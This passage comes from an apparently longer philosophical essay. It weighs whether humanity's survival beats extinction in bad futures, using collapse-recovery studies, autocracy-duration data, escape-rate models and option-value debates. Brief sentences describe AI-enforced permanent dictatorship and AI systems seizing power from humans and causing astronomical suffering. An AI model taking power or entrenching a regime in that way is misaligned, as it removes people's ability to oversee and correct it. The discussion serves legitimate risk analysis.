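The two-period model used an invented 30% chance that a bad world would turn good. There is some real evidence about recovery, but it comes from two fields because a world can be bad in two ways. People who have lost their power stations, hospitals and farm machinery in a collapse recover by rebuilding them, while people under a tyranny may still have all of these and recover by removing or outlasting their government. The 300 million have been through a collapse and also live under a tyranny.

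*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) defines a civilisational collapse as a large and lasting decline in the technology, economy and institutions that a global civilisation needs. It treats how long a collapse lasts separately from whether people can recover from it. Survivors might stay poor for centuries and still be able to recover, or they might recover from the collapse but remain permanently powerless in some other way.

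### Survivors of a collapse

Luisa Rodriguez, a researcher funded by the Forethought Foundation, studied whether a collapse would cause human extinction within about a generation. In her study, published on the Effective Altruism Forum, she defined a collapse as nearly all the world's industrial food, water, power and government systems failing together for more than six months. She considered three disasters, assuming a world population of eight billion.

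| Disaster | Alive just afterwards | Later survivors, if civilisation collapses | Extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pandemic that kills 50% and damages nothing else | 4 billion | Millions to hundreds of millions | Exceedingly unlikely |
| Nuclear war and nuclear winter that kill 90% | 800 million | Hundreds of thousands to hundreds of millions | Very unlikely |
| Nuclear and biological war that kills 99.99% | 800,000 | Probably tens of thousands | Fairly unlikely |

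In each case, she expects survivors to live at first on what is left in shops and grain stores. These supplies might last between a year and a decade, or longer if few people shared them. In the first two cases, many survivors would starve or die fighting over them. The rest would have time to learn to farm, fish or hunt.

These skills might be harder to learn than they sound. Rodriguez discusses European explorers who starved in places where local people lived well. The Franklin expedition, for example, died in the Arctic because its members could not hunt as the Inuit did. But probably between one and two billion people today are subsistence farmers and already know how to grow their own food. Other survivors would have books. Rodriguez checked a popular survival handbook for the knowledge the explorers had lacked and found almost all of it.

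Extinction also requires every group of survivors to die out. A population needs only about 100 to 1,000 people to remain genetically viable, so one surviving group could be enough. Suppose the 800,000 survivors of the worst disaster live in 80 groups of 10,000. If each group has a 90% chance of dying out, the chance that they all do is about 1 in 5,000. If each has a 99% chance, the chance that they all do is 45%. Rodriguez thinks 90% is the highest reasonable figure, but it is a guess, and the fairly small change from 90% to 99% makes extinction about 2,000 times more likely.

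The calculation assumes that each group's fate is independent of the others'. Rodriguez warns that if this assumption is wrong, the calculation underestimates the danger. If there were a 10% chance of a winter harsh enough to kill every group, the chance of extinction would be at least 10% no matter how many groups there were.

She thinks extinction becomes more likely than not once the number of survivors falls to somewhere between 80,000 and 8,000. She is most unsure whether natural disasters would be more frequent or severe than she expects, and whether frightened groups would avoid one another for so long that none stayed large enough to survive. She spent one to ten hours on most of the topics and describes the study as a first step. One expert she cites for the view that people would survive a nuclear winter, David Denkenberger, directs a group that studies how to feed people after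 such disasters. He commented that he does not expect extinction but thinks its probability is not negligible.

Other readers disagreed about whether the pandemic would cause a collapse. One argued that it would not, because half as many people would need half as much food and could farm the best half of the land. He noted that the Black Death did not reduce the food produced per survivor. Another replied that workers might stay at home for fear of infection, so the power and water would fail anyway. The first reader thought the real danger of extinction lay in future wars fought with millions of nuclear weapons and billions of drones that hunt down survivors, a scenario unlike any of Rodriguez's three disasters.

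### Farming and industry a second time

If people survived but never regained modern technology, they would remain poor and exposed to natural disasters. Rodriguez examined this possibility in a second study, which she later published as a rough draft, warning that parts of it are probably substantially wrong. She assumes that the survivors' descendants have lost industry and farming and live as hunter-gatherers.

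Farming would probably return. People in several parts of the world invented it independently after the last ice age ended about 11,700 years ago, which suggests that it needs a mild, stable climate but not much luck.

Industry is harder to predict because the industrial revolution happened only once. It spread from Britain too quickly for anyone else to invent it separately, so a single case doesn't show that it was a fluke. Some historians think the Roman Empire and China under the Song dynasty came close to industrializing. In the eleventh century, the Chinese had blast furnaces, printing with type and water-powered textile machines. Others think Britain had an unusual combination of cheap coal, high wages, colonies and scientific culture, without which industry might not have developed for tens of thousands of years.

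Rodriguez's best guess is that an agricultural society would take 10,000 years to industrialise if history were run again. On that assumption, 90% of reruns would industrialise between 500 and 30,000 years after the start of farming. On the more pessimistic assumption that industry had only a 10% chance of arriving as early as it did, the average wait would be about 90,000 years.

Survivors would have some advantages over the first farmers, including books, engines to take apart and a great deal of metal already mined. But earlier generations would have used up much of the coal and oil near the surface. Rodriguez estimates that recovery would be 3 to 90 times as fast as the original development of civilization. Her best guess is that it would take 100 to 3,700 years, and her pessimistic guess is 1,000 to 33,000 years.

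She then asks whether humanity would last that long. The long survival of the genus *Homo* suggests that the risk of natural extinction is about 1 in 870,000 a year, or about 0.1% over a 1,000-year recovery. She puts the overall chance of recovery at between 97% and 99.99%.

This range is less reassuring than it looks because it assumes that people will rebuild industry if they have enough time, and historians disagree about that. Rodriguez has also become more worried that survivors might never regain industry. Extreme global warming could make farming much harder, and temperatures might not return to present levels for hundreds of thousands of years. But *Update on civilizational collapse research*, a separate investigation, also concludes that most collapses would be temporary and that complete recovery is likely.

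People can improve these odds in advance. *Projections of Earth's Technosphere* (2026) models repeated collapses and recoveries, and treats the speed and extent of recovery as things a civilisation can change. The seed vault in Svalbard, Norway, holds more than a million samples that later farmers could plant. Collections of basic technical knowledge could also help.

However, a rebuilt civilisation could still be terrible. Rome had a large economy and millions of slaves. One reader of Rodriguez's first study said his main fear about a collapse was that humanity would regain its industry with worse values, or under a government it could not remove, not that everyone would die. Russell thought the luckiest survivors of a nuclear war would live under despots, so they might rebuild their industry and still live under tyranny.

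### How long autocracies last

Political scientists have recorded how long real autocracies last. *Autocratic Breakdown and Regime Transitions* (Geddes, Wright and Frantz, 2014) identifies 280 autocratic regimes that existed between 1946 and 2010 in countries with more than a million people. It defines a regime as the rules, often unwritten, about who can become a leader and whose interests count, so a regime can outlive its leader. Two shahs ruled Iran under one regime, and the clerics who replaced the second in 1979 set up another.

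The median regime lasted 14 years. Military regimes had about a 13% chance of ending each year and monarchies about 2%. Dictators lost power after about seven years on average, and about half the time their regime continued without them.

These figures make escape from tyranny look quicker than it is, because more than half of the regimes that broke down gave way to another autocracy, as in Iran. The median unbroken period people spend under autocracies of any kind before they get a democracy is 23 or 28 years, depending on the definition of democracy. If the chance of escape were the same every year, it would be between 2.5% and 3%. Using the 14-year figure would wrongly put it at about 5%.

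Geddes and colleagues also found that democracy followed less than one time in five when coups, uprisings, rebels or foreign armies brought a regime down, but nearly three times in four when the regime ended through an election or a change of rules by insiders. This is discouraging for the 300 million, whose best hope seemed to be a revolt. But it doesn't prove that force prevents democracy, because the harshest regimes may leave their opponents no other method and also destroy the courts and parties that a democracy needs.

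Many dictators have good reason to stay in power. Of those who ruled largely by personal discretion, 69% were exiled, imprisoned or killed after losing power. When a democracy replaced their regime, 60% of dictators escaped these fates, compared with 27% when another autocracy took over. A promise of safety might therefore persuade some to leave peacefully, though people whose relatives they had killed might not want to offer it.

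The chance of democracy after a breakdown also rose considerably when the Cold War ended. The United States and the Soviet Union had both supported dictatorships that served their interests, and this support shrank or disappeared. So the escape rate of 2.5% to 3% depends partly on what other countries do.

The figures have two more weaknesses as evidence for the argument for survival. Democracies sometimes fall, so an escape may not last. Even a lasting escape may not produce a world that is good overall, because a country can become democratic while most of its people remain poor.

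### A tyranny with no countries outside it

All 280 regimes had foreign countries around them, but a world tyranny would have none, so the 2.5% to 3% may be a poor guide to its escape rate. Hook gave the absence of foreign countries as one reason to expect resistance to be harder under such a government. A Cato Institute article similarly argues that people cannot "vote with their feet" by emigrating if one government rules everywhere.

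The economist Bryan Caplan thinks rivals also weaken a tyranny from the inside. In extracts from his essay "The Totalitarian Threat", posted on Econlib (2005), he notes that the main totalitarian regimes were short-lived. Hitler's lasted less than thirteen years. The Soviet Union killed far fewer of its own people after Stalin died, and China moved towards a market economy after Mao. Caplan asks whether these regimes were bound to be brief or the world was lucky.

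Caplan's answer depends on succession, because a totalitarian regime lasts only if each generation of leaders believes in it as firmly as the last. While richer and freer countries exist, the regime has to let its future leaders learn from them or fall behind, and what they learn may destroy their faith in the system. Gorbachev, for example, had risen through the Communist Party before he gave up Soviet control of Eastern Europe. A world government would have no competitors, so it could keep its future leaders ignorant without falling behind. Caplan therefore considers world government the main political danger, and he is most worried about technologies that would solve the succession problem.

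80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism* discusses technologies that might help a totalitarian regime last. Surveillance could expose plotters before they act, and technologies that alter behaviour could make people more obedient. If leaders lived longer, there would be fewer successions. If each ruler stayed in power for 120 years instead of 30, the regime would change leaders about eight times in a thousand years instead of 33.

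Powerful AI might remove several dangers to a regime at once, which is how the dictatorship in Greaves's "Secret lock-in" became permanent. Today, a dictator needs soldiers who will fire on a crowd and officials who will report their neighbours. If machines did this work, the soldiers and officials could no longer bring the regime down by refusing. A program that carried out the founder's aims would not grow old, and the regime could copy it exactly. But the machines might malfunction or have aims of their own, and the people controlling them could still quarrel.

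Quarrels among the powerful are the main reason to doubt that any tyranny is permanent. Von Mises, an Austrian economist, believed that dictators must follow public opinion or a revolution will overthrow them. Caplan (2007) replies in *Mises' democracy–dictatorship equivalence theorem* that this seriously overestimates the power of revolutions. Even if Caplan is right, dictators have to fear their colleagues. In the data that Geddes and colleagues use, the leaders of military regimes lost power at a rate of 16% to 20% a year, and many coups need only a few officers. Surveillance makes coups harder, but whoever runs it is well placed to plan one.

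Readers of Caplan's extracts on Econlib gave reasons both for and against expecting a bad world to recover. One observed that a world government would have no foreign enemy to blame for hardship or to justify emergency powers. Another mentioned that ancient Egypt lasted for thousands of years with little outside pressure. But Egypt is a better example of a long autocratic period than of a permanent regime, since it had about thirty dynasties and its central government broke down several times.

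For a regime to have an even chance of lasting a thousand years, its annual risk of ending would have to be only about 0.07%. Monarchies, the most durable autocracies in the data, had an annual risk of about 2%, which gives a chance of about 1 in 600 million of lasting that long. To have an even chance, a world tyranny would have to be nearly thirty times as durable as a typical modern monarchy. Having no foreign rivals might provide some of that extra durability, but nobody knows how much.

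Even if the regime fell, a better one might not replace it. Autocratic monarchy ended in eight countries during this period, and only Nepal replaced it with a democracy. A world tyranny might likewise be followed by a series of other fairly short-lived tyrannies, leaving people little better off.

In a passage he quoted on Econlib (2008), Caplan estimated a 5% chance that a world totalitarian government will emerge within a thousand years and last for at least another thousand. He admitted that this involved guesswork. 80,000 Hours puts the risk much lower because a regime would first have to take over most of the world and then make itself secure, and both steps look unlikely.

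The 300 million already live under a world tyranny, and neither estimate gives the chance that an existing one will last, because both also depend on how likely one is to emerge. If such a government has a 50% chance of emerging, Caplan's 5% implies a 10% chance that it will last a thousand years once it exists. If it has only a 10% chance of emerging, the same 5% implies a 50% chance that it will last that long.

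### Calculating with an escape rate

The two-period model allows only one chance of recovery. A more realistic model allows one every year. Suppose that each year in a bad world is worth −c and each year in a good world is worth g. A bad world turns good at a rate of h a year, and then stays good. Humanity dies out at a rate of r a year in either world. If extinction now is worth 0, the expected value of survival is:

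V = (hg/r − c) / (r + h)

The formula combines the misery before an escape with the benefits afterwards. On average, the bad world lasts 1/(r + h) years before people either escape or die out. The chance that they escape first is h/(r + h), and the good world then lasts 1/r years on average.

Suppose a year of misery is as bad as a good year is good (c = g = 1), humanity has a 0.1% chance of dying out each year (r = 0.001), and a bad world has a 1% chance of turning good each year (h = 0.01). The bad world then lasts about 91 years on average, for a loss of 91. It has about a 91% chance of turning good, and the good world is worth 1,000, so the expected gain is about 909. Survival is therefore worth about 818.

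V is positive when h is greater than rc/g, which here is 0.001, so survival is better than extinction if the chance of escape is more than 0.1% a year. People escaped from national autocracies after 1945 at a far higher rate than that. The chance is slightly lower, at 0.07% a year, for a regime that has an even chance of lasting a thousand years.

A permanent tyranny is worth −c/r, or −1,000. If people don't know whether their tyranny is permanent or has a 1% escape rate, survival is better than extinction only if the chance that it is permanent is below 45%. More generally, that chance has to be below (g − rc/h)/(g + c). The table shows how this limit changes with the other numbers when r stays at 0.001.

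| Misery per year (c) | Benefit per year (g) | Escape rate, if escape is possible (h) | Chance of permanence must be below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1% | 45% |
| 1 | 1 | 3% | 48% |
| 1 | 1 | 0.2% | 25% |
| 2 | 1 | 1% | 27% |
| 1 | 10 | 1% | 90% |

Raising the escape rate from 1% to 3% hardly changes the limit, because people in an escapable world will probably get out at either rate. Even immediate escape would raise the limit only to 50%. So better evidence about how quickly ordinary autocracies fall would do little to settle the argument, unless it also showed whether a world tyranny can be permanent.

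For the same reason, averaging the escape rates is a mistake. If a tyranny is equally likely to be permanent or to have a 1% escape rate, the average rate is 0.5%, and the formula then gives survival a value of about 667. The correct value is −91, the average of the values for the two cases, 818 and −1,000. Using the average rate gives the wrong answer because it implies that escape is eventually likely in every case, when it is impossible in half of them.

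The limit on the chance of permanence also depends on one's view of welfare. On the total view, the lives of the 300 million are good on balance, so c is negative and survival is better even if the tyranny is permanent. With a critical level of 10, a generation under the regime is worth −1,200 and a free generation is worth 15,000. At a 1% escape rate, survival is then better as long as the chance of permanence is below 92%. If the bad in people's lives counts double, the limit is 57%.

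The model may overstate the case for survival because it assumes that humanity faces the same risk of extinction before and after an escape. A free world might develop dangerous weapons that a poor police state never would. If the risk rose to 1% a year after an escape, the good world would last only 100 years on average, and the expected gain would fall from 909 to 91, exactly cancelling the misery. But the risk could instead be higher under a tyranny, for instance if its rulers fought one another with nuclear weapons, and escape would then be worth more than it is in the model.

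### Which numbers have evidence behind them

The escape rate has the best evidence, but only for single countries, because there has been no world tyranny to study. Geddes and colleagues' data include hundreds of regimes, and the figure of 2.5% to 3% would have to be at least 25 times too high for the true rate to fall below the 0.1% in the example.

The evidence on recovery from a collapse is indirect. Rodriguez's best guess is that rebuilding industry would take 100 to 3,700 years, which corresponds to a rate of between 1% and 0.03% a year. The slower rate is below 0.1%. But survivors without industry would have few ways to destroy themselves, so the natural extinction rate of 1 in 870,000 a year may be a better estimate for them than 0.1%. If c and g are equal, the escape rate then only has to be above about 0.0001% a year, and even the slowest recovery in her pessimistic range is well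 above that. However, the natural rate would no longer apply after people had rebuilt their weapons, and her estimates cover only the return of industry, not the growth of a decent society.

The 0.1% extinction rate in the tyranny example is invented. The natural rate has some support from the history of our genus, but it leaves out nuclear war, engineered diseases and everything else people might do to themselves. The values of c and g depend on how the people live and on where the zero point lies, and only the first could be studied.

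The chance that a tyranny is permanent matters most, and it is a guess. People who live under one can learn a little about that chance by waiting. Suppose they start out thinking there is a 20% chance that their regime is permanent, and an 80% chance that they have a 1% chance of escape each year. If nothing has changed after a century, they should raise the 20% to about 40%, since a regime that could fall would probably have fallen by then. After about 120 years, they should think permanence more than 45% likely. If c and g are equal, extinction would then look better to them than survival, even though their ancestors had been right to carry on. However, a government that had lasted that long would probably not let them choose extinction.

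## Whether future people would use the option well

In the two-period model, the option to stop raised the value of survival from −15 to 20, because successors in a bad world could end it and would choose to. Nobody today can instruct those successors, so the option's value depends on what they will know, what they will want and how much power they will have.

### The case for letting them decide

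Bostrom (2013) argues in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* that we should keep our ability to steer the future because our present understanding of value may be confused. We may not yet be able to imagine the best futures open to us. He describes a perfectly reliable genie that offers humanity any future it wishes for. Even if everyone agreed on the wish, they could choose a future that seemed best at the time but turned out to be dismal.

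According to Bostrom, later people would need more knowledge, sounder judgement, better global coordination, and more technology and resources than we have to choose well. They would also have to gain all this without corrupting their values. A world government like the one that rules the 300 million might coordinate people effectively, and in time it could develop powerful technology. But it would have good reason to censor what its subjects learn and to teach their children loyalty. Its successors could have far more power over the future than we do, and worse judgement about how to use it.

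William MacAskill argued in 2014 that even people who think human extinction would be good should want to prevent it for now, because later generations could still choose it and will probably understand ethics better than we do.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that humanity could last another million years. Someone is 75% confident that every year would be worth −1 and 25% confident that every year would be worth 1. Continuing is worth −500,000 on average, so extinction now, at 0, looks much better. But suppose that after 500 years of research people will know which value is right, and will choose extinction if it is −1. The first 500 years are worth −250 on average, and there is a 25% chance of another 999,500 good years. Waiting is then worth almost 250,000. Even if the research took 100,000 years, waiting would be worth 175,000.

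The argument works only if people's moral views improve, not just change. Brauner and Grosse-Holz observe that our ancestors would find our moral views as repugnant as we find theirs, and that people in every era tend to see their own values as obviously correct. They take this as a reason to doubt our present views and to expect that people with more time and better information would often judge better. This expectation is reasonable if people are free to argue with one another. But a regime that controls the schools could change its subjects' values just as much without improving them.

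Waiting is especially attractive when nobody knows how to average moral views. Rozendal (2019), in *Uncertainty About the Expected Moral Value of the Long-Term Future*, compares the total view with a view on which miserable lives weigh ten times as much as happy ones. The two views disagree about any world where the welfare in happy lives is greater than the misery in miserable ones, but less than ten times as great.

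The tyranny is a world of this kind. In one generation, the officials and ordinary subjects have 2,400 units of welfare (in millions) and the victims have −600, a ratio of four to one. On the total view, the generation is worth 1,800. On the other view, its value is negative, but how negative depends on how the ten-to-one weighting is applied. The generation is worth −360 if happiness counts for a tenth of what it does on the total view, and −3,600 if misery counts for ten times as much. Someone who finds both moral views equally plausible gets an average of 720 in the first case and −900 in the second.

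Philosophers do not agree on how to choose between these readings. Better moral philosophy might one day settle the choice, but only if somebody is alive to use it. Rozendal doubts that the choice will be settled soon, because every known theory about populations of different sizes has implications that many ethicists find unacceptable.

In the million-year example, though, a long wait does little harm. Whether people act on what they learn matters much more. If they learn that the future is bad, they might carry on anyway, and waiting is better than extinction only if they would stop in at least about two-thirds of those cases.

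### Why the option may be missing where people need it

Rozendal's thesis, from which *Extinction risk reduction has little option value* is an excerpt, restates Bostrom's argument in premises. Slightly condensed, they are:

1. We are deeply uncertain about our ultimate aims.
2. If we are, there is great option value in preserving our ability to recognise value and steer by it.
3. Preventing extinction preserves that ability.
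4. So preventing extinction has great option value.

Rozendal directs the objection at premise 2, but premise 3 looks weaker. People must survive to steer the future wisely, but survivors may steer it badly or lose control of it altogether. Bostrom can partly answer this because he argued for preventing every kind of existential catastrophe, including permanent tyranny, whereas Rozendal narrows the argument to extinction. But this answer doesn't help show that survival under a permanent tyranny is better than extinction, because on Bostrom's own account such a tyranny has already destroyed the ability to steer the future.

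The objection sorts futures by whether people could change course if they wanted to, and whether they would want to if the future looked bad. The table gives an example of each combination.

| | Would want to change a bad future | Would not want to |
|---|---|---|
| Able to | A wise and well-coordinated society | A strong government that doesn't care who suffers |
| Unable to | Subjects kept apart by police informers | Subjects brought up to believe that their world is good |

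Survival has option value only if society is wise and well coordinated, but such a society would probably have avoided a bad future already. If society lacks wisdom, coordination, or both, the future may well be bad, but people either can't stop it or don't want to.

Brauner and Grosse-Holz reach the same conclusion about a specific choice, whether humanity should settle other planets. To be worth deferring to, our successors would have to make that choice better than we could. They would need good values and an accurate idea of what space settlement would be like. They would also have to resist the profits from settlement and prevent any single group from setting out alone. A little progress doesn't help, because failing at any one of these could spoil the decision. If a civilisation had an independent 70% chance of meeting each of the four requirements, it would meet all of them only 24%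 of the time.

The chances are probably not independent. Societies that treat their members well may also find it easier to cooperate and to listen to evidence. This correlation would raise the chance that a society has all four strengths, but it would also concentrate those strengths in the societies that would have used space well anyway.

Brauner and Grosse-Holz estimated that the option is worth 0.07, in arbitrary units, assuming a 90% chance that the future's value lies between −0.9 and 0.9. If the possible values follow a bell curve centred on zero, this is roughly a third of the value of an option that always worked, which would be worth about 0.22. They call the option value fairly moderate and stress that it depends on one's moral and factual assumptions.

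A 2023 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *The option value argument doesn't work when it's most needed*, collects several versions of this objection. One comes from Lukas Gloor's writing on the practical implications of downside-focused views. Gloor thinks that if we leave moral philosophy to our descendants, people will act on such views only where they are "least needed", in a future run by thoughtful altruists who change their minds when they learn something new. He expects most future suffering to come from events that become irreversible before compassionate people have control.

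Rozendal doesn't conclude that preventing extinction is a mistake. The thesis argues that efforts to prevent it may have other large benefits, which don't depend on anyone later choosing to stop.

### Ninety per cent of mild futures, one per cent of terrible ones

The two-period model gave every bad future the same value of −50. To see why the objection matters, we can split the 70% chance of a bad world into a 50% chance of a mildly bad one, worth −10, and a 20% chance of a terrible one, worth −150. The average value of a bad world is still −50, so survival is still worth −15 if nobody can stop and 20 if successors always can.

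Now suppose that successors can stop in 90% of mildly bad worlds but only 1% of terrible ones.

| World | Probability | Value if it continues | Chance that successors stop it | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 30% | 100 | 0% | 30 |
| Mildly bad | 50% | −10 | 90% | −0.5 |
| Terrible | 20% | −150 | 1% | −29.7 |

After we subtract 10 for the misery of the first period, survival is worth −10.2, so extinction is better. The option to stop adds only 4.8, instead of 35.

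In this example, successors can still stop in about 65% of all bad worlds, but nearly all of these are worlds where stopping prevents little harm. Applying the 65% average to every bad world gives survival a value of 7.6, which wrongly makes it look better than extinction. Survival would be better only if successors could stop in at least about 35% of the terrible worlds.

The figure of 1% is invented, and critics of the deferral argument have not shown that the true figure is that low. A terrible world might in some ways be easier to end than a mildly bad one, since its inhabitants would have less to lose and would disagree less about whether life was worth living. But rulers who benefit from such a world would try harder to keep it going, and a regime that tortures people on a large scale would probably not let them vote on whether humanity should continue.

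### Survival also keeps worse outcomes possible

The worst outcomes in this debate are s-risks, which involve suffering on an astronomical scale. A world war or a brutal dictatorship on Earth would not usually cause enough suffering to count, so most discussions concern a civilisation that has spread through space or can create enormous numbers of minds.

Such a civilisation might cause suffering through indifference, for example to conscious digital minds it created to do useful work. Brauner and Grosse-Holz add that powerful agents could also cause suffering on purpose, out of sadism or to threaten a rival. In either case, the victims would be powerless and would depend on agents with little reason to stop the suffering.

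*The option value argument doesn't work when it's most needed* quotes a guide to s-risks by Anthony DiGiovanni, who gives two ways humanity might lose the ability to prevent them. People might settle distant stars before reflecting together on what to do there, and the distances would then make it very hard to coordinate. Or AI systems might permanently take power from humans and cause s-risks themselves. If these are the main dangers, keeping options open for later generations requires preventing s-risks as much as preventing extinction.

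Human control wouldn't be enough to ensure the option was used well either. One reader of the Forum post suggests that people might accept enormous suffering to get something they valued, or inflict it on outsiders and heretics as punishment. Reflection helps only if those who reflect care about the right things to begin with. The same reader imagines machines that want to fill the universe with paperclips but first debate long and carefully whether to make them green or blue.

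Another reader points out that survival creates option *disvalue* as well as option value, because people who keep their options open can also lose control and produce the worst possible future. Suppose the original two-period model, in which successors can always stop an ordinary bad world, also includes a one-in-a-thousand chance of a future worth −20,000 that nobody can stop. That chance has an expected value of −20, which cancels the 20 that survival was worth. Bostrom also allows that an existential catastrophe could be beneficial if it prevented a worse one that would otherwise certainly have happened.

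By the same arithmetic, though, one chance in a thousand of a future worth 20,000 would double the value of survival. We would need some reason to expect extremely bad futures to be more likely, or more extreme, than extremely good ones. Brauner and Grosse-Holz think that agents who value exactly what horrifies us should be rare, since most possible aims are neither ours nor the opposite of ours. Someone with a downside-focused view may still find the bad futures decisive.

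The 300 million are poor and live on one planet, so they could not cause an s-risk soon. They could cause one later if their society regains its technology and remains cruel. Bostrom warns that a civilisation may be doomed if it gains certain technologies before it has enough insight and coordination to handle them. On this view, it is better for a tyranny to fall while it is still poor than after it has grown rich.

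### Bad rulers and people with some power left

The objection is strongest if we treat humanity as a single agent. A wise and powerful agent would make its future good, so a bad future implies that the agent is foolish or weak. But in a tyranny, the people with power are different from the people who want change. The 300 million already know that their world is bad, but the police stop them from acting together, and Rozendal counts the ability to coordinate as a large part of the ability to change course.

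That ability can return quickly. If the rulers quarrel or the informers stop reporting, millions of people who already wanted change may suddenly be able to achieve it. Their world was bad until then because the people who wanted to change it were not the people with the power to do so, and the objection gives no reason to think that this must continue.

People also need much less virtue to use the option to improve. Refraining from settling space, or bringing humanity to an end, would require them to give up things they want for the sake of others. Prisoners and poor farmers who overthrow a regime may be thinking mainly of their own families. They can be selfish and mistaken about most questions in ethics and still make the world better.

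Turning a mildly bad world into a good one also gains more than ending it. If the bad world is worth −10 and the good one 100, ending the bad world gains 10, while improving it gains 110. In the example above, successors who could end nine in ten of the mildly bad worlds added 4.5 to the value of survival. Successors who could turn just one in ten of them into good worlds would add 5.5.

Suppose that nobody can stop, but that people improve half of the mildly bad worlds and 5% of the terrible ones. The first group of improvements adds 27.5 and the second adds 2.5, so the value of survival rises from −15 to 15. Survival is now better than extinction, even though people still almost always fail where life is worst, as the critics expect. The option to stop depends on success in the worst worlds, because they contain nearly all the harm it could prevent, but the option to improve can be worth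 a great deal even if it works only in moderately bad tyrannies.

This difference depends on good futures having value. If happiness has no value, so that a good world is worth 0 instead of 100, the same improvements raise the value of survival by only 4, from −45 to −41. The option to improve is therefore a weak reply to Gloor on the strictest downside-focused views.

It also does little for victims who can't take part in a revolt. Farmed animals can't organise, and neither could conscious programs whose owners controlled everything they did. If the victims have no power, any improvement has to come from people who benefit from the arrangement, or at least don't suffer from it. The case for the 300 million depends on those who suffer most from the regime being humans who can talk to one another and refuse to work.

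Even a successful revolt answers only part of the objection. The rebels might become tyrants, or they might build a decent society on Earth whose distant descendants treat other beings terribly. People who know their government is bad may be good judges of how to improve it, but that is little evidence of how anyone would act if they controlled a galaxy.

### What Gloor keeps of the argument

Gloor rejects the claim that even slight confidence that happy futures are valuable, perhaps 1% to 20%, makes preventing extinction a top priority. But he thinks option value makes preventing extinction "quite a bit" more important, and he gives three reasons.

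Some risks of suffering would remain even after people had reflected for a long time, and their descendants could still reduce them. This modest claim applies to societies that are mostly good, which the objection tends to imply have nothing left to fix.

Descendants would also know more about the world. They might make discoveries in infinite ethics, the study of how to compare worlds that contain infinite amounts of good or bad, or in anthropics, the study of what we can infer from our own existence. Gloor thinks such discoveries could change how people see the risks. For instance, they might learn that failing to act would allow much more suffering than we now suppose. If humans were extinct, they could do nothing about suffering elsewhere, so this possibility favours survival even on some downside-focused views.

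His remaining reason is that what people come to value may be linked to how much value they create. Suppose there is a 20% chance that people will conclude, after long reflection, that creating happiness is very important. By that standard, the future will be worth 100 if they reach this conclusion and 20 if they don't, for an average of 36. Someone who thinks there is a 20% chance that the standard is correct might multiply 20% by 36 and get 7.2. But if people would adopt the standard exactly when it is correct, the right figure is 20% of 100, or 20. The possibility that creating happiness is very important should then get almost three times as much weight in the decision.

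The calculation assumes that reflection leads people to the truth and that they then act on it, an assumption pessimists doubt. If people's conclusions were unrelated to what is valuable, 7.2 would be the right figure after all. Gloor says that option value becomes highly relevant only when one's confidence in the value of happy futures is reasonably large.

One reader asked for a different title for the Forum post because the post objects to one particular use of option value. The objection gives no reason to stop trying to keep options open, and if anything it supports preserving the conditions that make choices worth having, such as free argument and limits on any one group's power. The post's stated lesson is to put some effort into improving the futures in which humanity survives, not to consider making extinction more likely.

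### The debate since 2025

The Effective Altruism Forum debated the practical side of this question from 17 to 23 March 2025 (EA Forum, *Existential Choices Debate Week*, 2025). Users considered the statement that, "on the margin", making "our extinction" less likely is a better aim than improving the futures in which we survive. Tremlett (2025) explained in *Announcing* that they would vote by placing their avatars on a line from "strong disagree" to "strong agree", and could attach a comment.

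*Discussion Thread*, where the comments appeared, defines the terms. "On the margin" refers to the best use of the next talented person or funder who has no preference between the two options. "Our" refers to all intelligent life that began on Earth, so a future without humans may still count as survival. Several voters found this confusing because machines might kill everyone and survive. The organisers replied that a world of machines with no consciousness or moral value should count as extinction.

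Someone could vote against the statement and still want humanity to survive. Suppose humanity has a 90% chance of surviving and the surviving futures are worth 10 on average. Raising the chance of survival to 91% adds 0.1 to the expected value, while raising the average value of those futures to 10.5 adds 0.45. Someone who was very optimistic about humanity could therefore prefer to work on improving the future. A pessimist might cast the same vote because they think preventing extinction would only prolong a bad future.

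One voter made a version of the deferral argument, saying that the futures people envisioned a century ago would probably seem bad to us today, so it is safer to ensure that there is a future than to decide what it should be like. Another user replied that this argument defeats itself, because if every age's vision looks bad to other ages, we should expect to dislike the future we are trying to protect. That conclusion doesn't follow if later people can correct earlier mistakes. But if values change without tending to improve, the reply is a serious problem for anyone who wants to leave the decision to later people.

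Tremlett (2025) hosted a written discussion the same week, *Existential Choices Symposium with Will MacAskill and other special guests*, in which MacAskill said he thought lock-in this century was "quite a bit more likely" than extinction. He had in mind AI-enforced institutions, and also the possibility that whoever first settled a star system might be able to defend it against everyone else. He put the chance that intelligent life on Earth passes a point of no return towards extinction this century at perhaps 1% to 5%. Andreas Mogensen's first reaction was that extinction was at least as likely as lock-in, though he said much depended on what "lock-in" meant.

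This disagreement affects MacAskill's 2014 argument. If a bad lock-in comes within decades, later generations may not be free to stop, and people alive now would be among the last who could change course. Leaving the choice to wiser successors would then waste it. A good lock-in would be less worrying, but it would also leave later people unable to correct mistakes nobody had noticed.

Mogensen also asked whether improving values and institutions matters in the long run only if some lock-in preserves the improvements, since their effects might otherwise fade. MacAskill replied that today's choices can affect how a later lock-in turns out. Mogensen's worry is also somewhat encouraging for people living under a tyranny, because if good values fade when nothing preserves them, the loyalty that a regime teaches may fade too.

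Other work from 2025 questions whether anyone can estimate the value of the long-term future. The preprint *Axiological Cluelessness* argues that we appear to be largely or completely ignorant of whether that value is positive or negative. It finds that a strong form of this ignorance makes reducing existential risk less cost-effective than some global health charities. DiGiovanni's work that year concerns unawareness, the problem that our actions may have kinds of consequences nobody has thought of yet.

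Unawareness undermines the calculation that made waiting attractive, although it seems at first to favour waiting because later people may think of possibilities we have missed. The million-year example lists every outcome and gives each a probability. If survival could lead to outcomes missing from the list, some might be far better than anything on it and others far worse, and we have no obvious way to tell which matter more.

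Tremlett (2026), in *Help me refine the Forum's-choice debate topic*, planned a debate for late March on whether a world where AI goes well for humans will, by default, also go well for other sentient beings. If it won't, those who suffer could be further removed from those who make the decisions than in any human tyranny. People might be free, prosperous and well informed and still see no reason to change course, because the suffering would fall on animals or conscious machines.

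Someone who can't tell whether the future will be good might still want humanity to survive because only living people can notice mistakes and solve problems. But this doesn't show that survival would be better for welfare, since people could use the same abilities to cause harm, and an outsider who is clueless about the future can't tell which they would do. The 300 million have much more evidence for the claim because they know what is wrong with their world and who is responsible.

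## Reasons to value survival and agency apart from welfare

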